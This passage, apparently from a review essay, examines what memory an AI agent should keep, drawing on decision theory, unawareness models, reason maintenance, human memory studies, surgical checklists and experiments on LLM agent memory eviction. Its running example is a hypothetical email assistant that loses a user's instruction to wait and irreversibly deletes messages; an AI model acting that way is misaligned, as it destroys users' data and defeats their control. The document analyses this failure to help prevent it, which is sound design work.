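Suppose the assistant has two notes and room for one. The first is a rule that it needs once in 2,000 decisions, and breaking the rule when it applies means a loss of 10,000. The second is a preference about how to sign replies, which comes up in every second decision and is worth 1 each time. With these illustrative figures, the rule is worth 10,000/2,000 = 5 per decision and the preference is worth 1/2 = 0.5. As with the sesame and olive notes, ranking notes by use keeps the less valuable one, the preference, while ranking them by Chen and Cheng's record score keeps the rule.

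An ordinary test would probably make the wrong policy look better. In 500 decisions, the chance that the rule never comes up is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78%. In most tests of that length, the assistant that kept the preference would therefore score about 250 points higher.

Chen and Cheng found a similar difference in a simulation of refunds, where an agent could keep a note about either online or in-store eligibility. When they swapped which channel had the more expensive mistakes, a policy that ranked notes by the consequences of the agent's actions changed its choice in 243 of 400 cases. A policy that scored notes on features such as topic relevance and emotional intensity never changed its choice, and neither did one that also learned which notes improved its predictions.

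So the claim is right about policies that ignore losses, but it is not an objection to a policy that weighs them. A rare rule isn't always the better note to keep. If breaking the rule meant a loss of less than 1,000, it would be better to keep the preference.

### How little disuse proves

To rank notes by expected loss, an agent has to estimate how often it will need each one. Suppose it has made 500 decisions without needing the rule. If it estimates the rate as 0/500, the rule looks worthless. But if the true rate were 3/500, the agent would still have about a one in twenty chance of making 500 decisions without needing the rule, so by the usual statistical standard it can't rule out that rate. The rule could then be worth as much as 60 per decision. By the same standard, the agent would have to make about 60,000 decisions without needing the rule before it could conclude that the rule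 was worth less than the preference.

A slightly different formula avoids the estimate of zero. In one comparison, Chen and Cheng estimated the chance of needing a record as (m + 0.5)/(n + 1), where later tasks had needed m out of n similar records. For 500 decisions without a use, this gives about 1 in 1,000. The rule is then valued at 10 per decision, which is twice its true value, but the agent keeps it. However, every other note that has gone unused for 500 decisions, such as an old shopping list, gets the same estimate, so the agent can distinguish the rule from these notes only by the losses.

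A harder problem is that these calculations treat all 500 decisions as alike. Decisions about sorting and summarizing messages give almost no indication of how often the assistant will need the rule once it starts deleting messages, and another 60,000 such decisions wouldn't help.

### Obeyed prohibitions leave no trace

The count of uses may also be too low. The log records each reply the assistant signs the way the user likes, but when the assistant obeys a rule against deleting messages, the log simply contains no deletions, as it would if the assistant had never considered deleting anything. According to *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, such rules "leave no positive trace when obeyed", and models follow them less reliably as a conversation grows. A rule could prevent a disaster and still have no recorded uses. Developers can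 avoid this by having a separate program enforce the rule and log each action it blocks.

The agent also gets no signal that the rule is gone, because it never tries to look the rule up, whereas a program with a cache would request the missing item. The first sign of trouble may be a complaint from the user.

Developers can get some of the missing feedback by adding random checks. Chen and Cheng tried this in a simulation of their batch-testing agent, whose logs showed only how retested batches turned out. They chose at random which records the agent kept, which would normally allow a fair comparison, but 12 of the 18 combinations of situation and kept records had no recorded outcomes. They then randomly checked batches that the agent had released or held without a retest. Using the results to revise the retention policy reduced the loss on 5,120 further batches by 20.2%, from 6,000.8 to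 4,789.6. But the 1,494 checks, at 1.2 each, added up to 1,792.8, more than the 1,211.2 they saved.

The worst mistake in that simulation caused a loss of only 8. Checks could be far more useful where one mistake causes a loss of 10,000, but random checks find such mistakes slowly. If developers checked a quarter of all decisions, they would see a case involving the once-in-2,000 rule about once every 8,000 decisions.

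### Propositions that leave no doubt behind

An agent that loses its belief about a proposition can become unaware of the proposition, not just uncertain whether it is true. Economists have found unawareness hard to model mathematically.

The usual model starts with a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. A proposition is the set of states in which it is true. An agent knows a proposition if it is true in every state that the agent considers possible.

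Some economists hoped to represent unawareness by letting agents reason badly about these states. In one example, a dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at a dog intruder. The night is silent, so Sherlock Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson draws no conclusion and still considers all three possibilities open. In the model, he doesn't know there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But the model also implies that he is aware of being unaware of it, which makes no sense.

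Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that no model of this type can avoid the problem. They required three things of unawareness:

1. An agent that is unaware of a proposition doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it.
2. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular proposition.
3. An agent that is unaware of a proposition is also unaware of being unaware of it.

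Let W be the proposition that the user told the assistant to wait, and let U be the proposition that the assistant is unaware of W. Suppose U is true. Then the assistant is also unaware of U, so it doesn't know U, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know U. But no agent can know that it is unaware of W, so "the assistant doesn't know U" is true in every state. In the standard model, an agent knows whatever is true in every state, because it is true in all the states the agent considers possible. The assistant therefore does know that it doesn't know U, which is a contradiction. So in the standard model, the assistant can't be unaware of W.

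Letting agents miss some of the things that are true in every state doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues add only the assumption that an agent aware of a proposition must know trivial truths about it, such as "W implies W". All trivial truths are true in exactly the same states, so they are a single proposition in the model, and an agent that misses one misses them all. An agent that is unaware of even one proposition is therefore unaware of every proposition and knows nothing.

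Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states to describe both the world and the agent's view of it. They sketch an alternative in which the agent has its own, less complete states, where W is neither true nor false. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed a more general model that allows for unawareness among several people. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) shows that slightly weakening one of the assumptions is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Philosophers still disagree about whether the original result covers every kind of unawareness.

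The result is a reason not to treat a dropped proposition as an unlikely one when designing an agent's memory. A large enough potential loss can make an unlikely proposition worth checking, but the agent can't weigh the loss if it never considers the proposition.

But dropping a proposition doesn't always make an agent unaware of it. A language model has learned in training that users sometimes ask an assistant to wait, so even after compaction has removed such an instruction, the model could still consider that there may have been one. With common kinds of rule like this, the danger is that the agent could ask whether one was given but doesn't. The agent is much less likely to think of a particular fact, such as which folder contains the only copy of Rue's audit receipt.

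### Becoming aware again

If the agent finds the missing possibility, it has to fit that possibility in among its other beliefs. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules possibilities out. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, studied the opposite case, in which an agent discovers new possibilities. They proved, from assumptions about how such an agent makes choices, that the possibilities it had already considered should keep their relative probabilities.

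For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the user will be pleased with a tidy inbox and a 10% chance that the user will not care. It then finds a mention of the instruction to wait and realizes that the user might be furious. If it gives this new possibility a 50% chance, the other two fall to 45% and 5%, which is still a ratio of nine to one.

Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't determine the 50%. They compare this to ordinary Bayesian theory, which leaves an agent's starting probabilities open. Their account also begins with the discovery, so it doesn't help an assistant that never finds the mention.

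The agents in this theory act as if their list of possibilities were complete, however often they have been surprised. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) therefore adds an outcome called "none of the above". A patient choosing between two medicines, each of which may succeed or fail, faces four combined states. If each medicine may also have an outcome that nobody can yet describe, there are nine. The patient can then give the five new states a probability, and look forward to the unknown outcome or fear it.

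The assistant could likewise reserve a 1% probability for having forgotten some limit on what it may do. This fits the conditions that Dekel and colleagues set, because an agent can know that it is unaware of something without knowing what. An agent that has dropped a proposition therefore needn't feel certain. But this general doubt applies equally to every action the assistant might take and doesn't help it identify the forgotten limit. The doubt is most useful as a reason to check before doing anything irreversible.

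### Conclusions that outlive their caveats

An agent may also keep a belief and lose the condition that limited it. Suppose the assistant learns that the user has a backup until Friday and concludes that deleting messages is safe until then. Compaction reduces this to "deleting messages is safe", and the assistant deletes them on Saturday.

Harman extended his advice against clutter to the reasons for beliefs. According to Feldman's review, Harman thought people shouldn't try to remember these reasons, and should give up a belief only if they positively believe their reasons for it were no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* links this view to experiments in which people kept beliefs after learning that the original evidence was unreliable, because they had forgotten that the beliefs came from it. The assistant would make the same mistake if the user mentioned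 on Saturday that the backup had expired, because nothing in its notes connects this news with its belief that deleting is safe.

Feldman objected that some beliefs are better justified than others once their reasons are forgotten. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him. If he believed that it would be sunny for Sunday's picnic without a forecast or a similar track record to rely on, that belief would be unjustified. "Deleting messages is safe" is more like the picnic belief, because it depends on something that changes.

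In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a system that does keep track of reasons, called a reason maintenance or truth maintenance system. Each reason lists some beliefs the agent must hold, some it must not hold, and the conclusion that follows. The assistant would believe that deleting is safe if it believed that there was a backup and did not believe that the backup had expired. If the assistant then learned that the backup had expired, the system would withdraw the conclusion and whatever depended on it, unless the assistant had another reason for the conclusion.

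The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued that keeping track of reasons takes far more effort than it is worth, since people seldom have to withdraw one. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, answered that Gärdenfors had not compared this method with his own, which ranks beliefs by how firmly the agent holds them. If every reason lists only beliefs that the agent must hold, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. If reasons also list beliefs that must be absent, as caveats usually do, the time can grow exponentially, but Doyle argued that Gärdenfors's method is no faster. Millgram adds that keeping track of reasons is hard for people but easy to program.

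Reasons take up memory too, so a retention policy may drop them, and then neither Harman's approach nor a strict version of Doyle's is safe. Under Harman's approach, the assistant keeps beliefs whose reasons it has lost, including outdated permissions such as "deleting messages is safe". Under the strict version of Doyle's, it gives up all such beliefs, including prohibitions such as "do not delete the audit folder". It would be safer to let a permission lapse when its reason is lost and keep a prohibition until someone withdraws it. Doyle's system could do this, because it allows a belief to stand until the agent learns of a direct challenge to it.

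### How far the replies go

One reply to the whole argument is that expected loss already covers rare harms if the losses are entered correctly. This answers the point about frequency, but it doesn't show how often an agent will need a rule in a kind of task it hasn't yet done. Designers must also be careful about what they count. In another of Chen and Cheng's refund simulations, a rule given the true costs had the lowest total loss, 2,709, compared with 2,916 for a policy that learned from the outcomes of its actions, though this difference could be due to chance. The rule also issued 205 wrong refunds, while the learned policy issued 105. If the designers had underestimated the harm of a wrong refund, they might have chosen the worse policy.

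Another reply is that the agent can keep a full external record and restore anything it has dropped, including the reasons for its beliefs. This removes most of the danger of deletion, but something must still prompt the agent to check the record. A fixed habit of searching it for standing constraints before every irreversible action would do this, whether or not the agent expects to find any. Missing feedback and unawareness are therefore serious problems for a record alone, but much less serious for a record combined with this habit. The habit must also survive compaction, unless separate software enforces it.

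Keeping every caution would crowd out other things the agent needs. Suppose it has forty cautions, one worth 5 per decision and the other 39 worth 0.01 each, and each would take the place of a preference worth 0.5. Keeping all forty gains 5.39 and loses 20. If the agent can't tell which caution is the valuable one, each has an expected value of only about 0.13, so the best policy is to drop all forty, even though none of the loss estimates is wrong. The agent might do better to replace them with a single rule, such as "ask before doing anything irreversible", if that rule covers the valuable one.

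## Evidence from human memory

People forget most of what they see and hear and still function, so human memory is a long-tested example of a policy for deciding what to keep. There is good evidence that people tend to forget what they are unlikely to need, but much less that memory protects rarely needed facts that would be very harmful to forget.

### Forgetting and the chance of need

Around 1990 the psychologist John Anderson began to ask what a memory should do, given the demands of daily life, and whether human memory does it. In this rational analysis of memory, people retrieve memories as if they went through them in order of how likely they were to need each one now, and stopped when the next was not worth the effort. If p is the chance that you need an item, G is what you gain by retrieving it and C is the cost of considering it, you should stop when

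C > pG.

Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, measured how p changes over time in two years of New York Times headlines, in speech to children, and in nearly five years of email Anderson received. Readers of a headline have to remember who the named person is, and Anderson had to remember the sender of each new message. For the headlines and email, they used 100 days of history and checked what came up on the next day. For speech, they used 100 utterances and checked the next one.

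Past frequency was a good guide to whether something would appear again. A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing in them the next day. The corresponding figures were 18% for a sender of email and 15% for a word spoken to a child.

The odds also fell with the time t since the last use, roughly in proportion to t^(−d). The exponent d was 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. For headlines, doubling the time since a word last appeared cuts its odds by about 40%, whether the gap grows from one day to two or from forty to eighty. The fitted curve gives a word about a 12% chance of appearing one day after its last use, 2.6% after ten days and 0.5% after a hundred.

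Human forgetting has a similar shape. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them later. Anderson and Schooler fitted his savings after T hours with the formula 47.56 × T^(−0.126) percent, which gives 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. The savings fell by a third between the first hour and the end of the first day, and if they had kept falling by a third every day, almost nothing would have been left after a month.

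The exponent for Ebbinghaus's memory is much smaller than those for the three records. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts only that both curves will be power functions. The match in form therefore can't show that people forget at the right speed.

The spacing effect is a more demanding test. People who study something twice do better on an early test if the two sessions were close together, and better on a late test if they were far apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same reversal in all three records among items that had come up exactly twice. A name that appears twice in one week and then disappears for a month probably belonged to a passing story. They concluded that memory has this structure because the environment does, but conceded that the match could be accidental.

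A later prediction, about how cues combine with recency, failed. *Recency and Context* (Schooler and Anderson, 1993) found that in headlines and in speech to children, a strong cue multiplied a word's odds of appearing by about the same factor however long ago the word had last appeared. "Virus" was a strong cue for "AIDS", for example, which appeared in about 1.8% of all headlines but in 75% of those that contained "virus". If memory simply copied the environment, a strong cue would help people remember by about the same factor at any delay. But in four experiments, people forgot more slowly when they had a strong cue. In the last experiment, with 33 participants, the forgetting exponent was 0.45 with a strong cue and 0.65 with a weak one.

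This is mildly encouraging for rarely needed facts that have an obvious cue. Seeing your friend's cousin again might remind you of her sesame allergy, even if you haven't thought about it for two years. But the experiments measured delays in numbers of trials, not years.

### From a good fit to a good policy

Forgetting in line with past demand is a good policy only if the purpose of memory is to supply what people are most likely to need, with little effort. The stopping rule also includes G, the gain from retrieving an item, but Anderson and Schooler measured only p. They counted every appearance of a word equally, regardless of its importance. The headline data therefore don't show whether human memory would keep a rarely needed but important fact, such as the cousin's allergy.

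The policy may also be wrong in a new environment, because past demand is a guide to future demand only while a person's circumstances stay much the same. Someone who moves from France to Britain has spent years checking for traffic from the left before stepping into the road. Their frequent and recent use of this habit suggests that it is very likely to be useful again, but in Britain the nearest cars come from the right.

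### Keeping details for an unknown use

People often can't predict which details of an event will matter. In *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision-making via access to detailed events*, Nicholas and Mattar used a game to test how people deal with this. In each round, participants saw six pictures, each worth a positive or negative number of points. After a 90-second distraction, they accepted or refused offers such as "blue", which would give them the total points of all the blue pictures. Players who knew that only color would count could keep a running total for each color, while others had to remember individual pictures and add up the values of the relevant ones when the offer came.

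Nicholas and Mattar ran one experiment with two groups of players. In some rounds they told players whether the offers would be about color or category before showing the pictures, and in other rounds only afterward. The two groups chose correctly 69% and 72% of the time with advance notice, and 60% and 63% without it. Without notice, players also took longer to decide in rounds where they remembered more pictures, which suggests that they were searching through individual memories.

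Advance notice made almost no difference to how many pictures players could recall at the end of the round. Players in one group recalled 52% with notice and 51% without it, and those in the other recalled 62% and 61%. So people kept details even when they had good reason to think they wouldn't need them for the offers.

The next experiment tested whether those details were useful. For eight rounds, each player got only one offer per round and knew in advance exactly which feature it would be about. In a final round, the players unexpectedly got offers about every feature. Those with advance notice were right 78% of the time on the offer they expected but only 57% of the time on the others, where guessing would give 50%.

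Nicholas and Mattar describe detailed memory as a backup, because the 57% score is about what players had scored in earlier rounds without notice. But players who had no notice in the final round scored 67% on the same kinds of offer, which suggests that preparing for one offer made people worse at the rest. The note about Verbena similarly served the assistant badly once the client wanted something else.

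Chen and Cheng cite these experiments as a reason to let software agents keep details when they are unsure what is coming. That seems reasonable, but the players knew that a memory test would follow every round, which gave them another reason to remember the pictures. In a fifth experiment, players recalled 12 of 21 photographs on average in a surprise test, but the experiment did not vary how much they knew in advance. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) cite the psychologist Egon Brunswik's argument that behavior in a constrained environment is evidence only about that environment, and a game in which students remember a few pictures for several minutes is very constrained.

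### Remembering what is worth more

Experiments on value-directed remembering vary G, the gain from retrieving an item, and hold the chance of needing it constant. In 2002 Alan Castel and colleagues gave younger and older adults lists of 12 words, each worth between 1 and 12 points, and asked them to score as many points as they could by recalling words. Both groups remembered the high-value words best. The older adults recalled fewer words in total than the younger adults, but about as many of the most valuable ones.

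This is the best evidence here that people take the stakes into account and give up less valuable items first when memory is limited. But the experimenters told everyone what each word was worth, whereas someone who hears the cousin mention her allergy has to judge for themselves that it matters more than her remark about the weather. Every word was also equally likely to be useful, so the experiment does not test whether people would keep a valuable item that they would probably never need.

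### Forecasts from an imprecise memory

Even the best possible memory of a given size can produce beliefs that look irrational. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, model someone who has to estimate the fixed average of a series of numbers, and who sees the latest number exactly but has only a noisy memory of the earlier ones. The memory can carry only a limited amount of information from one number to the next, but it is as useful for forecasting as that limit allows.

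In the simplest case, each number is independent of the others. If the forecaster remembers an estimate m and then sees a number y, the new estimate is

m + γ(y − m).

γ increases as the remembered estimate becomes less certain. The forecaster stores the new estimate, but next time remembers only a fraction λ of it, plus random noise. With a perfect memory, λ would be 1.

Suppose λ is 0.8, so the memory carries about 1.2 bits from each number to the next, and the forecaster's initial uncertainty about the average is as large as the spread of the numbers around it. Then γ settles at about 0.31, and each new number moves the estimate 31% of the way toward it, however long the series has been running. With a perfect memory, the hundredth number would move the estimate only about 1% of the way, and the forecaster would eventually learn the average almost exactly. With the noisy memory, each number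 has only about 55% as much influence as the one after it. A number from ten steps back has almost no influence, although it is just as informative as the latest one.

This bias is the reverse of the one in Wilson's model, where an agent with a few memory states holds on to its early impressions. Different limits on memory can make opposite biases optimal, so finding either bias in people is weak evidence that their memory is well designed.

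Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues compared their model with an experiment by Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues, in which people watched a series of numbers and forecast later ones. People overreacted to the latest number, most strongly when successive numbers were unrelated, and the model does the same. The economists fitted the model to forecasts one step ahead, and it also roughly matched the amount of overreaction in forecasts two, five and ten steps ahead.

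That is a good result for a simple model, but it is indirect evidence about memory because the comparison uses people's forecasts, not what they remembered. The data also could not separate the precision of their memories from their initial uncertainty. Overreaction could come from a poor memory, but it could also come from a reasonable belief that the average was drifting, which would lead even someone with a perfect memory to favor recent numbers.

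In the model, the bias appears because the forecaster updates a remembered estimate after each number. If the forecaster could see all the numbers at once and read them easily, the bias would disappear.

### Forgotten intentions in skilled work

Forgetting has no serious consequences in these experiments, so they give little idea of how well memory protects people from disaster. Research on aviation is more relevant, much of it on prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. In 2003 Jessica Nowinski, Jon Holbrook and Key Dismukes studied reports that airline crews had sent to a US safety database. In 74 of the 75 reports that described a memory failure, someone had forgotten to do something they intended to do. Crews send in these reports voluntarily, so the figures don't measure how often such failures happen, but they suggest that experienced pilots forget intentions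 far more often than facts.

In 1987 the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit without extending the wing flaps and slats, which give a plane extra lift at low speed. The crash killed 156 people. The pilots certainly knew that a plane needs its flaps for takeoff. They used this knowledge on every flight, and their lives depended on it, so both p and G were very high.

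The rational analysis of memory explains which items should be easy to retrieve, but a pilot also needs a prompt to retrieve them at the right moment. In routine work, finishing one step usually prompts the next. Before the Detroit crash, a runway change disrupted the crew's usual sequence. They did not carry out the checklist that included the flaps, and the alarm that should have warned them had no power.

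The crew had retained everything they needed, so a good retention policy would not have prevented their failure. It resembles the failure of an email assistant that has a stored instruction to wait but doesn't look it up. Rare intentions may be even more vulnerable to this kind of failure, since people have less chance to build a routine around them.

### Checklists as outside memory

A checklist reminds people of an item even if it rarely matters and they last needed it long ago. Developers can do something similar for a software agent by pinning a rule so that it is exempt from compaction. The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery and is mixed.

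In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on eight hospitals in eight countries that had introduced a 19-item surgical checklist. The checklist included the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any known allergies. The study compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the serious complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the improvement. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

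In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had pushed hospitals to adopt checklists. They compared more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. After they adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

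The Ontario result is compatible with checklists modestly reducing deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving of deaths like the one in the 2009 study. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that the most likely explanation was that many Ontario teams had not really used the checklist. This is plausible, because a team can tick every box without carrying out the checks. But even if he is right, the 2009 estimate is not a good forecast of what happens when a government tells hospitals to use a checklist, because halfhearted use is one result of such an order.

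Neither study isolates the value of outside memory. The checklist also asks team members to introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong, which may make people more willing to speak up. Having a list also doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. The 2009 study tracked six basic safety steps, and only 57% of patients received all six after the checklist was introduced, up from 34% before.

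## Experiments on what language-model agents should forget

Researchers can run a software agent through the same task twice and change only what it remembers. Most of the experiments below used small or inexpensive models. Several of these, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, came out in 2024 or 2025 and are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Their exact scores are out of date, but comparisons between memory policies on the same model may hold up better.

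### Eviction with a fixed capacity

When a memory is full, first-in-first-out deletes the oldest record, whereas the least recently used rule deletes the record that has gone unused the longest. Suppose an agent with room for two notes wrote note A on Monday and note B on Tuesday, then used A on Thursday. If it needs space on Friday, first-in-first-out deletes A and least recently used deletes B.

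A decay-based rule gives each record a strength that fades over time, for example as e^(−t/S), where t is the record's age and S sets how slowly it fades. The agent then deletes the weakest record. If S is the same for every record, the weakest is always the oldest, so the agent deletes records in the same order as under first-in-first-out. The two rules differ only if something other than the passage of time, such as the agent using a record, changes S or resets t. Learned scoring uses past data to predict which records the agent will need.

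*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) compared such rules on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with GPT-5-mini as the agent. After each task the agent stored a summary of what it tried and whether it succeeded, and in later tasks it could retrieve the five most similar summaries. Reddy's method, TraceRetain, scores each memory by a weighted sum of features such as its age, how often the agent has used it and whether the attempt succeeded. One version has fixed weights, and another, TraceRetain-CEM, finds its weights by trying many combinations on 20 tasks.

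In two runs of 100 tasks, the agent completed an average of 86 tasks without memory and 97.5 with unlimited memory. With room for 50 memories, it averaged 96 with both first-in-first-out and TraceRetain-CEM, and 97.5 with fixed-weight TraceRetain. In one of the runs, deleting memories at random did as well as fixed-weight TraceRetain. Memory clearly helped, but the choice of eviction rule made no measurable difference, partly because the scores were already close to 100.

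For a harder test, Reddy followed each genuine memory with three artificial records of failed attempts at the same task. The share of retrieved memories that were relevant fell from 15.8% to 3.8% with first-in-first-out, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% with TraceRetain-CEM. But the agent completed 94 tasks with first-in-first-out and 97 with TraceRetain-CEM, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reddy acknowledges that this test favors TraceRetain. Every artificial record was a failure, and TraceRetain has access to which records are failures, so a rule that deleted failed attempts might have done as well.

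The fixed weights penalize memories that are old, unused, repetitive or about failures. If an agent made a serious mistake long ago and hasn't looked at the record since, that record is penalized for being old, unused and about a failure, even though it might be the warning the agent most needs.

### Learning from what the agent reused

In *Learning What Not to Forget*, Lia and Mazumder (2026) trained a scorer to pick out the steps an agent should keep in memory. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent writes code to carry out a user's request and hidden tests check the result. They first ran GPT-4.1-mini on 90 training tasks without deleting anything, and counted a step as worth keeping if it introduced an identifier, such as a login token, that at least three later steps used. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict this from ten features of the step,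 such as its length and whether it contained code or an error message.

During a new task, the system keeps the older steps with the highest predicted probability per token until it has filled 2,048 tokens. For example, it chooses a 100-token step with a probability of 0.3 (0.003 per token) before a 300-token step with a probability of 0.6 (0.002 per token). It always keeps the user's request and the last five steps.

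The table gives the number of tasks that the agent completed.

| Policy | Easy (57) | Medium (48) | Hard (63) | All (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33 | 21 | 20 | 74 |
| Learned scorer | 42 | 18 | 9 | 69 |
| First-in-first-out | 34 | 13 | 11 | 58 |
| Summaries by a language model | 33 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Overall, the learned scorer performed almost as well as keeping the full history, but it completed fewer than half as many hard tasks. Some of its lead over first-in-first-out may come from having more memory, because first-in-first-out kept only the last five steps, while the scorer kept those and up to 2,048 tokens of older ones.

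The summary policy was also at a disadvantage, because it kept only the last step word for word. When Lia and Mazumder let it keep the last five, the agent completed 17 medium tasks and 8 hard ones, almost as many as with the scorer. Over three runs of the medium tasks, the scorer averaged 36.8% and the improved summaries 31.9%, which Lia and Mazumder treat as a tie. The scorer still needs much less computation, because it doesn't call a language model.

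In one task, a user wanted to request $28 from a roommate through a payment app. The agent needed the token it had received at login. With first-in-first-out, it lost the token and spent 33 of its 49 steps logging in again. With the scorer, it kept the exact token and finished in 18 steps. This kind of loss is easy to detect because the app rejects requests without a token.

Lia and Mazumder warn that their scorer could learn to delete constraints that the user states once and the agent then obeys without mentioning them, because a constraint is labeled as not worth keeping in the training data if no later step repeats anything from it. They did not test this. The risk is limited to constraints that the user adds partway through the task, since the original request always stays in view.

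### Similar wording and useful evidence

Many memory systems group and retrieve records by how similar their wording is. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* tested this approach on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about them. For each of 1,000 pairs of questions, it measured how similar the related parts of the conversation were. It then combined the evidence for both questions, shortened it to fit one memory slot, and checked whether a model could still answer both.

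Similarity is a poor guide to which records an agent can safely merge. Its rank correlation with the share of correct answers was 0.103, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers used similarity to tell pairs that could share a slot from pairs that couldn't, it ranked them correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Once there is a question, DeMem, which separates histories that call for different answers, finds more of the evidence than a similarity search does in the same amount of space. It found 83% of the passages that annotators had marked as necessary, compared with 66% for the similarity search and 89% for a selection made with knowledge of the right passages. The gap between DeMem and the similarity search was widest for questions about time, where DeMem found 81% and the similarity search 54%. If someone has described two beach holidays,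 for example, similar wording won't show which one a question is about.

With GPT-4o-mini, DeMem's answers scored 0.911 out of 1, compared with 0.637 for similarity search and 0.888 for the best competing system. DeMem's lead over that system is small compared with the variation between runs. A separate model also graded DeMem's answers while it was building its memory, and an agent in actual use seldom gets such feedback. With Qwen2.5-14B, DeMem scored 0.490, while two other systems trained on feedback scored 0.466 and 0.450.

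A narrower experiment gives better evidence for choosing records by their effect on decisions. The researchers changed only how the similarity-search system selected evidence, keeping the same stored text and answering model, and its score rose from 0.637 to 0.725. But DeMem still missed 37% of the conflicts when deciding which records to separate, so it does not reliably protect a record whose loss would be serious.

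### Outdated facts

Deleting or hiding records can also improve answers. Li and Li tested several versions of RD-Forget with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than the models above. Besides the 78 questions about changed information described earlier, they used 86 questions about a long conversation and 100 that require a chain of facts. For example, to work out which city someone works in, the system may need to know who employs them now and where that employer is.

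| Version of RD-Forget | Conversation | Changed information | Chains of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 91.86% | 93.59% | 74.00% |
| Outdated facts stay active | 68.60% | 60.26% | 51.00% |
| Memory written before the question | 77.91% | 82.05% | 56.00% |
| Set-aside facts cannot return | 88.37% | 91.03% | 65.00% |

Leaving outdated facts active lowered accuracy the most on all three sets. Writing the memory before the question was known lowered it by about 12 to 18 points. This version resembles compaction, except that it still used the question later to choose among the entries. An agent that compacts its history and then works from the summary alone might lose more accuracy.

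The smaller differences are less certain. When Li and Li ran the complete system twice, its scores on two of the sets differed by 2 to 3 points between the runs. Preventing set-aside facts from returning lowered the score on changed information by a similar amount, a difference of only two questions.

### Wrong labels

RD-Forget relies on a language model to decide which facts are out of date. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) studied what happens when such decisions are wrong. The test questions were about facts such as where someone lives, and each question came with about ten stored statements whose correct labels were known. One policy showed the model every statement without labels, and another deleted the statements labeled as outdated.

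On 204 of these questions, deletion with perfect labels raised accuracy by 0.186 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 0.230 for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet, the largest of the three models, gained the most, so these results provide no evidence that better models can ignore outdated facts. Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. When nearly half were wrong, deletion lowered accuracy by 0.176 to 0.181.

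Deletion stopped helping when the share of correct labels fell to between 67% and 76%, depending on the model. Which labels are wrong also matters, so accuracy above this range does not guarantee a benefit. A simple rule that labeled 81% of statements correctly gave GPT-4o-mini no improvement. The rule ignored statements that repeated an earlier one word for word, so if someone moved from Boston to Austin and back, it would still treat Austin as their home.

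To compare the two kinds of error, Vinayaka gave Haiku 150 questions with either false drops or false keeps. At a 20% error rate, deletion raised accuracy by 0.180 with false keeps, but by only 0.047 with false drops. At a 40% error rate, deletion raised accuracy by 0.107 with false keeps and lowered it by 0.033 with false drops. A model that sees both an old and a new address can sometimes work out which is current, but it can't recover a missing address.

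Unreliable labels can still do damage when every statement is kept, if the labels stay attached. With GPT-4o-mini, showing all the statements with perfect labels raised accuracy by 0.157, but showing them with the least reliable labels lowered it by 0.118. Deleting statements according to those same unreliable labels lowered it by 0.123, which is only slightly worse. The correct fact was still there when nothing was deleted, but it was labeled as something to disregard. If nobody has checked the labels, it is safer to show the statements without them.

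A trial on a sample can help developers decide whether to delete. For each of six error rates, Vinayaka chose deletion only if it had improved accuracy on 102 sample questions, then applied that choice to 102 others. Accuracy averaged 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. Developers need to know the correct answers to the sample questions, and the sample has to resemble the agent's later work.

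These questions came from templates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of text. On 100 new questions from a published test, deletion raised accuracy by only 0.03, which could be due to chance. The system had extracted the necessary evidence for only 26 of them, so the labels usually could not make a difference.

In these experiments, a false drop and a false keep each lead to at most one wrong answer. The email assistant could make a false drop by deciding that "please tidy this up" had replaced "do not delete anything until I confirm", and this could destroy hundreds of messages. A false keep might only make it ask for confirmation unnecessarily. Avoiding false drops is therefore much more important for the assistant than one would conclude from the accuracy figures.

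### Authority and the cost of mistakes

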